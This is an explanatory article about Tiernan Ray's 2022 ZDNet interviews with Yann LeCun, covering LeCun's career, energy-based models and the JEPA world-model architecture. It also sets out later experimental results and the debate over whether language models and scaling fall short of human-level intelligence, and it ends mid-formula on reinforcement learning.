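# Tiernan Ray's ZDNet interviews with Yann LeCun on the future of deep learning

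## Who are Tiernan Ray and Yann LeCun, and what did Ray publish?

In 2022 the technology journalist Tiernan Ray published two long question-and-answer interviews with the computer scientist Yann LeCun on the news site ZDNet. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and one of the pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. In the first interview, *Meta's AI luminary LeCun explores deep learning's energy frontier*, published that spring, LeCun described the kind of learning system he hoped to build. In the second, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, published in September, he defended a position paper on the same plan and said that his colleagues' most successful methods were "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT about two months later, so the interviews record a prominent sceptic's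 reasons just before the technology he doubted became famous.

### LeCun's career and the ideas behind it

LeCun came to the subject around 1980, when he was an engineering student in France and found a book transcribing a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget over whether language is innate. In it, Seymour Papert of MIT, one of Piaget's allies, praised the perceptron, a simple learning machine from the 1950s. LeCun looked for more research on such machines and found that almost nobody in the West still worked on them. He recalled on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that Papert himself had co-written the late-1960s book that killed the field.

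The perceptron's descendant is the neural network, a mathematical function that consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. Its output becomes an input to the next layer. Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training procedure finds them with the help of a loss function, which is a formula for how wrong the network currently is. If $f_w(x)$ is the output of a network with weights $w$ for an input $x$, and $y$ is the right answer, the loss over $N$ examples is

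$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the gap between the output and the answer. The procedure works out which small change in the weights would lower $L$ fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats.

In a network with several layers, it is hard to tell how much an early weight contributed to the final error. LeCun told Mitchell that researchers in the 1960s missed the solution mostly because their units were binary, and an output that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow. Backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. LeCun found a related method as a student and published it in French. Geoffrey Hinton, who was then working on backpropagation, could at least read the equations, and in 1987 LeCun moved to Toronto to work with him.

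There LeCun began experimenting with the convolutional network, the invention for which he is best known. An ordinary network treats every pixel of an image as a separate input, so it has to learn to recognize a handwritten 7 separately at each position on the page. A convolutional network applies small filters to patches of the image, using the same weights at every position, so what a filter learns in one place works everywhere else. LeCun took the layout partly from research on the visual cortex and partly from the neocognitron, a Japanese model of the same idea that predated backpropagation.

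LeCun took the code to Bell Labs in New Jersey in October 1988. A group there had about 7,000 images of zip-code digits, a collection then considered huge. Within two months, his network had beaten every earlier result on those images. By the mid-1990s, Bell Labs' work had led to commercial products that read the amounts on cheques.

The zip-code work used supervised learning. Every training image came with the correct digit, and the loss measured how far the network's answer was from that label. LeCun's slides for *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (2019) summarize the method in one line: "When the output is wrong, tweak the parameters of the machine." The drawback is that the method needs a great many labels, which people have to supply.

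Reinforcement learning uses no labels. The system acts, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. It suits games, which a computer can play as many times as needed. According to the same slides, one system needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play on a set of 57 Atari games to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes, and a program for the board game Go played 20 million games against itself, on 2,000 graphics processors over 14 days. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal wrote in *Deep Learning for AI*, their joint Turing lecture, that supervised learning needs too many labels and that learning from reward alone needs "a very large number of interactions" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021).

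A large language model, the third method at issue in Ray's interviews, is a large neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows as $p$ falls. No one needs to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. This makes the training a form of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting one part of unlabelled data from another. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

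LeCun became head of image-processing research at AT&T Labs in 1996 and joined New York University in 2003, according to the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun*. In late 2013 he became Facebook's director of AI research while keeping his university post. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him, Hinton and Bengio its 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize. Ray once called it the 2019 award, possibly because the association didn't announce it until 27 March 2019, the date of Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*.

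LeCun has since left Meta, a move he discussed with Melissa Heikkilä in the Financial Times' *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* in January 2026. He is now executive chairman of a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), and still a professor at New York University. Brown University (2026) reported in April that AMI Labs had recently raised more than $1 billion, and quoted LeCun calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He was voicing doubts about language models in 2022 while his employer was building them, and the company he now chairs stands to gain if those doubts are correct.

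### Ray and his articles

Ray came to AI from business journalism. He has covered technology and business since 1994, according to *About Tiernan Ray*, and spent more than a decade at the American investment weekly Barron's. SmartPlanet's *Tiernan Ray*, a staff biography, also lists Bloomberg and SmartMoney among his employers. In 2019 he was also writing for Fortune, whose *Tiernan Ray* page includes an article on the supercomputer of the chip start-up Cerebras and one on bias in hiring software. He writes about AI for ZDNet, and his questions reflect his interest in money and hardware. When LeCun argued in the September interview that larger networks would not be enough, Ray answered that the industry would keep scaling because "the semiconductor crank of GPUs really works".

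Six of his ZDNet pieces deal with LeCun or with the dispute around him:

1. *High energy: Facebook's AI guru LeCun imagines AI's next frontier* (2019) reported on a talk that LeCun gave at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The institute's page for *Energy-based Approaches to Representation Learning* puts the talk on 16 October 2019. Its subject was energy-based models, which score how well two pieces of data fit together.
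2. In February 2020 Ray reported on the three Turing laureates. The occasion was probably their joint appearance in New York at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, on Sunday 9 February by the dating in Synced's *AAAI 2020* (2020). Each of the three gave a talk and a panel discussion followed, according to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020).
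3. The energy interview of spring 2022 took up the Princeton talk again. LeCun said he had changed his mind since then about which kind of model to build.
4. The interview of September 2022 concerned his position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which he had posted that June.
5. *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022) was an interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wanted to answer what LeCun had said about him in September. Another site had reposted it by 24 October.
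6. *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* appeared on Monday 23 January 2023 and reported on an online talk.

Ray begins each of the three interviews with an introduction in which he interprets the conversation and picks out quotations. He then prints the exchange itself, which he describes in September as a "lightly edited transcript", so readers can check the introduction against it. In September's introduction, for instance, LeCun sums up a rival camp's view in one clean sentence about tokenizing everything and training gigantic models. In the transcript, the same sentence includes a "kind-of", a "basically" and the claim that researchers "petrify" everything. "Petrify" is almost certainly a mishearing of "patchify", a term for cutting an image into patches that a language-style model can process.

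The differences in framing are bigger. According to the September headline, LeCun believes that most of today's AI approaches "will never lead to true intelligence". Ray wrote that this contention was "implied if not articulated" in LeCun's paper. The Indian news agency IANS dropped that qualification in a story it released on 29 September, which Lokmat Times ran as *Most of today's AI will never lead to true human intelligence* (2022). The story presented the claim as something LeCun "has said" and combined two separate remarks into a single quotation.

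Ray later added replies from Marcus and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to the September transcript, placing each reply where LeCun had criticised the person. He also apologised to Marcus for not checking one of LeCun's remarks before publishing it.

### The January 2023 report on ChatGPT

The last of the six pieces reports remarks LeCun made on Zoom to a small group of journalists and executives, though it is easy to mistake for an interview. It probably reached people who had never read the interviews. LeCun was the guest at a 90-minute session of the Collective[i] Forecast, a discussion series run by a company that sells AI sales software. Cade Metz of the New York Times asked him whether the public would ever associate Meta's AI laboratory, which LeCun had founded, with breakthroughs as it did OpenAI. LeCun's answer included the comments on OpenAI that made the headline.

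Ray quoted LeCun as saying, "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative." The headline dropped the first five words, which matter because the rest of LeCun's argument was about specific techniques and who had come up with them. ChatGPT runs on the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its training begins with self-supervised learning, which LeCun said he had advocated since before OpenAI existed. He traced the first neural language model to Bengio, about 20 years earlier. Ray added that Bengio's work on attention, a way for a network to weigh the relevant parts of its input, later became central to the Transformer.

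OpenAI had then refined the system with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rank well. LeCun credited Google's DeepMind with this method, but researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI jointly wrote the 2017 paper that established it for deep networks. His account of the other items is largely accurate.

LeCun called ChatGPT "well put together" and compared it with two earlier feats of engineering: IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the self-driving vehicle with which Sebastian Thrun won a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. He said Thrun's vehicle had not been scientifically new either, "just very well engineered", and that he was not going to criticise OpenAI for that. But he denied that the company was ahead, saying that besides Google and Meta,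 half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology.

LeCun said with a laugh that Google and Meta had released nothing like it because both "have a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up". He promised Metz that Meta would release such systems too, and not only for text. He expected "generative art" to be big and thought it could help the roughly 12 million shops that advertise on Facebook. Most are small family businesses that cannot pay for a well-designed advertisement, and a program could make one for them.

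The next day Jacob Carpenter of Fortune published a reply, *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* (2023). The headline added that this was "only half the story". Carpenter thought that Ray's headline read like "a classic case of Silicon Valley sour grapes" but that the article was milder, and he reported that AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun's basic points. He thought the other half of the story was the product. Even if every large company had much the same technology, people had taken to ChatGPT because it caught their imagination and was reliable enough to use, and Microsoft was already building OpenAI's systems into its own services. LeCun replied to his critics on Twitter that Tuesday. He wrote that he was correcting a public perception of ChatGPT as a unique breakthrough "far ahead of everyone else", not criticising OpenAI's work or its claims.

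Carpenter also recalled that Meta had released two comparable systems in 2022, which weakens LeCun's explanation for the lack of a rival to ChatGPT. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released that summer, was sometimes incoherent or offensive and sometimes repeated conspiracy theories. In the autumn Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, but took the demonstration down after three days because the model's answers were so unreliable. Fear for its reputation may well have held Google back, but Meta released its systems, and they performed badly. If the underlying techniques really were common property, the engineering that LeCun praised in passing accounted for most of the difference between Galactica and ChatGPT.

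## How would the machine LeCun described learn, predict and plan?

Ray opened the spring 2022 ZDNet interview by asking what LeCun meant by self-supervised learning. LeCun gave examples from images and video. A network might get part of a video and have to predict what happens next. Or it might have to determine whether one clip continues another, or whether two pictures show the same object. LeCun built his proposal on this easier matching task, which doesn't require the network to produce video.

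### Energy instead of probability

An energy-based model expresses the judgement as a number, the energy $E(x,y)$, which is low if an observation $x$ and a candidate $y$ for the missing part fit together and high if they don't. Several values of $y$ can have low energy at once, so the model can accept many continuations of the same clip. A network that has to give one answer can't do this. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that training pushes such a network towards the average of all the possible futures, which is blurry even when the individual images are sharp.

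The usual way to allow for several futures is to give each a probability. Energies convert into probabilities by a formula from statistical physics:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it requires going through every possible $y'$. That is easy for the next token in a text, because the vocabulary is a finite list. But a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about $10^{473{,}000}$ possible images. A video is a sequence of many such images. LeCun's advice to Ray was to "forget about probabilistic modeling" and work with $E$ alone. To choose an action, a machine only has to find the option with the best score, and dividing every score by the same $Z(x)$ doesn't change their order.

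This argument is weaker than it sounds, because $Z(x)$ is intractable only for a model that scores the whole video at once. A language model avoids summing over all possible paragraphs by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, each of which needs only a small sum. A video model can do the same with compressed patches of video. Giving up probabilities also has drawbacks, which Dawid and LeCun acknowledge. It becomes hard to tell how uncertain the model is, and energies have arbitrary units, so one can't simply combine two models that were trained separately. *VJEPA (2026)* puts an explicit probability distribution back into LeCun's design for this reason, though the survey *From Generation to Simulation (2026)* describes the evidence for that variant as theory and toy experiments so far.

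### Collapse, and two ways to prevent it

Training has to lower the energy of pairs that belong together, but a model trained only to do this can collapse, meaning that it gives every pair low energy and learns nothing. Suppose that two networks, called encoders, turn $x$ and $y$ into lists of numbers, and that the energy is the distance between the lists. If both encoders always output the same list, whatever the input, every pair has zero energy.

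Contrastive methods prevent it with counterexamples. For each matching pair $(x,y)$ the trainer also supplies a mismatched pair $(x,\hat y)$ and minimizes a loss such as

$$\max\big(0,\; E(x,y) - E(x,\hat y) + m\big)$$

which reaches zero only when the mismatched pair has an energy at least $m$ higher than the matching one. LeCun told Ray that he had invented such methods himself, for twin networks called Siamese nets, and that he now thought them "doomed". The printed transcript has the procedure wrong at this point. It has LeCun pushing the energy up for incompatible pairs and then pushing it down "for the ones that are incompatible", where he must have meant the compatible ones.

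LeCun's objection is that two images can match in only a few ways but differ in a vast number of ways. He compared this to Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. If it took ten counterexamples to cover each dimension of the data, two dimensions would need 100 and a hundred dimensions would need $10^{100}$. LeCun told Ray that the number required is exponentially large. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he says more cautiously that it "may grow exponentially" in the worst case. A trainer doesn't have to cover the space evenly and can look for mismatches that the model currently gets wrong.

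LeCun preferred regularized methods, which use no mismatched pairs. They add a term to the loss that limits how much of the space can have low energy, so that lowering the energy in one place forces it up elsewhere. He had changed his mind because two methods that worked had appeared in the previous two years, both from his own group: Barlow Twins and its successor VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization. VICReg takes a batch of $n$ matching pairs, encodes them as vectors $v_i$ and $v'_i$, and minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

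$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \lVert v_i - v'_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \mu \sum_j \max(0,\, 1-\sigma_j) \;+\; \nu \sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}^2$$

The invariance term pulls the two vectors of a matching pair together. The variance term pushes $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of component $j$ across the batch, to at least 1, which prevents the constant output that causes collapse. The covariance term pushes the covariance $C_{jk}$ between different components towards zero, so that they don't repeat the same information. VICReg computes the variance and covariance terms for both sets of vectors.

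LeCun wanted to maximize the information in the vectors, but in the September interview for ZDNET he admitted that nobody knows how to measure it. Ray asked whether Claude Shannon's information theory had already solved that problem. LeCun replied that Shannon's formula requires the probability of each possible message, and that estimating those probabilities for video would take a trained predictor, which was the original problem. VICReg therefore uses correlation as a stand-in. LeCun pointed out that this can fail. For example, points along a spiral can have uncorrelated coordinates even though a single number, the position along the spiral, determines both.

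An example with four points shows the same thing with easier arithmetic. Suppose a vector is equally likely to be $(\sqrt2, 0)$, $(0, \sqrt2)$, $(-\sqrt2, 0)$ or $(0, -\sqrt2)$. Each coordinate averages 0 and has variance $\tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 = 1$. In every case one coordinate is 0, so the product of the two is always 0 and their covariance is 0. This fully satisfies VICReg's variance and covariance terms. Each coordinate is 0 half the time and $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ a quarter of the time each, so it carries $\tfrac12\cdot1 + \tfrac14\cdot2 + \tfrac14\cdot2 = 1.5$ bits of information. Two independent coordinates would carry 3 bits, but four equally likely points carry only $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, a third less.

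VICReg reduces the problem by passing the vectors through another network, the expander, before it computes the loss. LeCun has since moved to a stricter test, SIGReg, which appears in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture he gave at Brown University in April. SIGReg takes the distribution of the vectors along each of many directions and pushes it towards a bell curve. If the vectors as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution, zero correlation does imply independence. The four points would fail this test, since each coordinate takes only three values.

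### Predicting without the leaves

LeCun's name for the complete design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns $x$ into a summary $s_x$, another turns $y$ into a summary $s_y$, and a predictor tries to get from $s_x$ to $s_y$. The energy is the size of its error:

$$E(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big), \qquad F(x,y) = \min_z E(x,y,z)$$

$D$ is a distance. The latent variable $z$ represents whatever matters about $y$ but can't be worked out from $x$. If $x$ shows a car approaching a fork in the road and $y$ shows it a few seconds later, $z$ might be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. The model tries both values and keeps the one that gives the lower energy.

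LeCun's standard example is a self-driving car on a road lined with trees. The car has to predict what other drivers and pedestrians will do. A generative model predicts the whole video, so it also has to predict how every leaf will move in the wind. In a JEPA, the encoder of $y$ can drop the leaves so that the predictor doesn't have to predict them. When he spoke at Princeton in 2019, LeCun still favoured generative models with latent variables. He told Ray in September that attempts to train on images by reconstructing them, as had worked for text, had been "a complete failure".

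The latent variable can cause collapse in another way. If $z$ can hold as much information as $s_y$, the predictor can copy $z$ to its output without using $x$, so for every $y$, some value of $z$ gives zero energy. The trainer therefore has to restrict $z$, for instance to a few discrete values. With $K$ possible values, at most $K$ predictions can have zero energy.

The leaves in the example are both unpredictable and irrelevant, but the training only rewards the encoder for dropping what is hard to predict. The encoder could therefore also drop a ball rolling out from between parked cars, which is hard to predict but matters to a driver. The terms that preserve information work against such losses, but they don't distinguish relevant information from irrelevant information. As a partial remedy, LeCun suggested in the position paper that the system also be trained to predict some quantities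 that people already know to be relevant. This brings back a little of the human guidance that self-supervised learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Planning as optimization

A JEPA becomes a world model when its predictor also receives an action. From the present state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ it predicts the next state, and it can then feed its own prediction back in to look further ahead. To plan, the machine imagines a sequence of actions, predicts where they lead and adds up a cost $C$ over the predicted states:

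$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t), \qquad F(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

The machine then lowers $F$ by gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure used to train a network, but it changes only the actions and keeps the weights fixed. LeCun stressed to Ray that this is inference, not learning. Once the plan is good enough, the machine carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

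LeCun acknowledged that none of this was new. Engineers in the early space age planned rocket trajectories in the same way. They had equations for how a rocket responds to thrust, simulated a series of commands, measured how far the rocket ended up from its target, and passed the error backwards through time to correct the commands. LeCun's machine would instead learn its model from data, because nobody can write down equations for what happens in a kitchen or on a street.

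The position paper places the world model in a machine with six modules:

- Perception estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what will happen next.
- The cost module scores how bad a state is for the machine.
- The actor proposes actions and improves them.
- Short-term memory stores states, both real and imagined, together with their costs.
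- The configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand.

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is fixed in advance and contains the machine's basic drives, such as avoiding damage or, for a legged robot, standing up. The critic learns to predict the future intrinsic cost, so the machine doesn't have to simulate everything to the end. LeCun wanted no learning in the intrinsic cost so that the machine's behaviour couldn't drift, and his later argument about safety depends on this.

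Planning this way is slow, so the paper also includes a faster mode. The machine can train a simple network to imitate the plans it has worked out, then act from that network directly, much as a practised driver no longer thinks about the pedals. LeCun compared the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation. He also guessed that the brain has only one world-model engine, because people can concentrate on only one demanding task at a time, and that consciousness controls it. He called this "a crazy idea" in the spring. The configurator, which is supposed to coordinate all the other modules, is the least developed part of the design, and in September LeCun described its role as speculation too.

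LeCun illustrated long-range planning for Ray with a trip to San Francisco. He has to get to the airport, so he has to find a taxi, so he has to leave the building, so he has to get out of his chair, and so on down to individual muscle movements. Nobody plans the whole trip in muscle movements, and LeCun's paper proposes stacking JEPAs so that the machine can also plan at several levels of detail. The upper levels predict further ahead in less detail, and their "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet. "Be at the airport" becomes a cost, and the lower level looks for movements that reduce it. Uncertainty makes this much harder. If $z$ can take $k$ values at each step, there are $k^t$ possible futures after $t$ steps, and the machine has to discard most of them unexamined. LeCun told Ray that current systems couldn't really plan in this way and that he hoped his architecture would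 make it possible.

### What researchers have built since 2022

In September 2022, LeCun told Ray that joint embedding worked "really well for image recognition" but that "there's difficulties" in using it to train a world model. He acknowledged that some might be insurmountable. When Ray asked how to test such a system, LeCun suggested Atari games, though the best-known test so far used robot arms.

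In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun (2025), trained an encoder of about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid patches of each video and had the network predict the encodings of the missing patches. To avoid collapse, they took the targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. In his 2026 slides, LeCun classes this method as distillation, separate from VICReg and its relatives, so V-JEPA 2, the flagship JEPA, doesn't use the kind of regularization he had recommended to Ray.

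The encoder did best on motion. With a small classifier on top, it reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognizing hand movements, compared with 69.7% for the best rival video encoder in the same comparison. In predicting what a cook would do one second later, it had the right action among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, up from 27.6% for the previous best system. It scored 85.1% on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, behind the 88.0% of SigLIP 2, a model that learned contrastively from images and captions. The two models had different training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the training method, but contrastive training was evidently still competitive.

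Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They tested the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The success rates below are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

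| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These results are good evidence that a JEPA can learn a usable world model mostly from video, but much of the 2022 plan was missing. The predictor has no latent variable, and the cost is the distance between the predicted state and a picture of the goal. Instead of using gradient descent, the planner samples hundreds of random actions, keeps the best and samples again around those, which takes 16 seconds per action. A planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. The JEPA planner looked only one action ahead. For picking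 and placing, the experimenters did the hierarchical part of the planning themselves by supplying two pictures of intermediate stages. They also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked.

The largest attempt since then is *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), which trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on 6,692 hours of activity by 12 kinds of robot, or 15,022 hours of video counting every camera. Prediction error fell smoothly as computing power increased, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. Some abilities appeared only at large scale. In simulation, for example, no model could push an object towards a target until its training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

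This time the real robot got one picture of the final state and no intermediate pictures. The largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the two systems, because they received their goals in different forms and had different training. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting partly because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. Still, the JEPA did worse than π0.5 at picking and placing, which takes several steps and is where planning ought to help most.

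The difficulties that LeCun mentioned in 2022 have therefore shifted from training towards planning. Several groups can now train JEPA world models that don't collapse, and *Vision-Predictor-Action (2026)* names LeWorldModel, which uses SIGReg, as one example. But *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models (2026)* calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". Errors build up as a model bases predictions on its own earlier ones, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The proposed solution is to stack models, and *AD-E2E-JEPA (2026)*, a paper on self-driving cars, cites recent work that shows the potential of this approach. LeCun's April slides still present the idea as a diagram, though the example is now a trip from his New York office to Paris rather than one to San Francisco.

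## Why did LeCun say current approaches would fall short, and was he right?

LeCun wanted machines to learn world models partly because he expected other approaches to fall short of human-level intelligence. In the September 2022 ZDNET interview, he named larger language models, reinforcement learning, generative training on images, and hand-engineering driverless cars for each unusual situation. He compared his colleagues to people who have built a ladder and now want to reach the moon. He said they needed a rocket, though he couldn't yet give them the details of one.

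The "never" in Ray's headline is more final than anything LeCun says about these methods in the transcript. When Ray said the industry meant to keep scaling because it worked, LeCun agreed that it should. He said networks get better as they get bigger, and that the ones with common sense will be big. Ray's question drew out the clearest statement of LeCun's view in the interview, but Ray's introduction omits the endorsement of scaling. It also quotes LeCun as calling his peers' pursuits in general "necessary but not sufficient", a phrase he uses only about scaling in the printed exchange. He did call supervised and reinforcement learning "insufficient", and he thought giant language models were missing "essential pieces". Those criticisms would justify "never" only if nobody added the missing pieces, and researchers have added a good deal since 2022.

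### Language models and scaling

One missing piece was knowledge of how the world works, which LeCun thought animals get mostly by watching. Another was reasoning, by which he meant searching for a way to minimize an objective function, as his proposed machine would do to plan. Language models in 2022 didn't do this kind of search; they generated one token after another and couldn't take a token back.

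Results in mathematics count heavily against his prediction. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how its agents solved that problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. Checking the proof in the formal language Lean took another 17. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's internal Claude models.

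LeCun now treats mathematics and programming as exceptions. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble, whose investment firm backs his company, that language models do well there because reasoning in those fields more or less consists of "the mere manipulation of symbols." Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun also argued at a panel in Seoul in October that code and mathematics are predictable sequences, while most of the real world isn't.

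He made no such exception in the 2022 interview, and predictability is a poor explanation, because nobody could predict the next line of an undiscovered proof from existing text. LeCun and Manyika (2026) touch on a better explanation in *Learning Abstractions*, which is that a computer can check a program or a proof, so a system can rate its own attempts. LeCun also told Gamble that the real mark of intelligence is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems without training for them. An open problem in mathematics is a very clear example of an unfamiliar problem.

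LeCun argues that much of science is finding the right representation. For example, putting the Sun at the center explained why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. A defender of LeCun could point to how little mathematicians have learned from the proofs. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but had so far learned very little from it. That may only mean that the model explained a good idea poorly.

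The evidence from ordinary work is more mixed. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators rate the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

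The research group Epoch AI set a harder test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group took tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held models to the standard it expects of its staff. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the grading scale and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and reuse existing ideas, roughly as one would expect of systems that search too little. But none of this work takes place in the physical world, so the failures are weak evidence that a model trained on video would do better. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) rates Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer,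 a definition that deliberately leaves out physical work.

Whether any of this refutes LeCun's 2022 claim depends on which systems he meant. Companies train today's reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and run them as agents that use tools, test their code and try again. LeCun told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He considers this a very primitive form of search, and he told Gamble that writing out the reasoning is "very, very inefficient".

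On that reading, no success by a reasoning model can refute the claim that scaling alone is insufficient. LeCun was right that something was missing but, at least for mathematics and software, wrong about what it was. He had wanted to add search in an abstract space and a world model learned by observation. As far as the companies have disclosed, they instead added search in ordinary tokens and a great deal of reinforcement learning to the same kind of network. The search was not always enormous. The October results used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, on average, and Leech and colleagues reckon that this rules out the swarm of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

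Even so, LeCun's own position has hardened since Ray interviewed him, and Ray's "never" describes his 2026 position better than the one he held then. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarizes a January interview in which he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end". Speaking to Gamble, he answered "Absolutely no" to his own question of whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence or something similar.

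The argument he likes best is a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends about a million bytes a second to the brain:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^6 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun made a similar comparison in Paris in July. The comparison is good evidence that text leaves a lot out, but weaker evidence of how much visual data intelligence needs, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what came a moment before, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any of it. The leading models also train on images, so few companies are relying on text alone, which is the approach LeCun argues against.

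Robots are better evidence for him. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. LeCun's explanation is that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions. His description of them to Gamble as "completely incapable" is hard to reconcile with agents that repair large programs. But those agents can often run the program, see what breaks and undo the change, whereas a robot can't undo dropping a glass, so it depends much more on predicting the result beforehand.

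### Reinforcement learning

LeCun told Ray that reinforcement learning would be "a cherry on the cake". The comparison comes from a 2016 lecture, in which he called unsupervised learning the cake and supervised learning the icing. He later changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised". He ranked the methods by how much information their training signals carry. A reward is a single number, perhaps at the end of a long game, whereas a video gives the learner millions of numbers to predict. In September he had in mind David Silver of DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, and the view that "reward is enough".

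Reasoning models have made the cherry a good deal more important. In the simplest version of their training, the model attempts a problem several times and a program marks each answer $y$ with a reward $R$ of 1 or 0. The trainer then changes the weights $w$ in the direction

$$\big(R(y) - b\big)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

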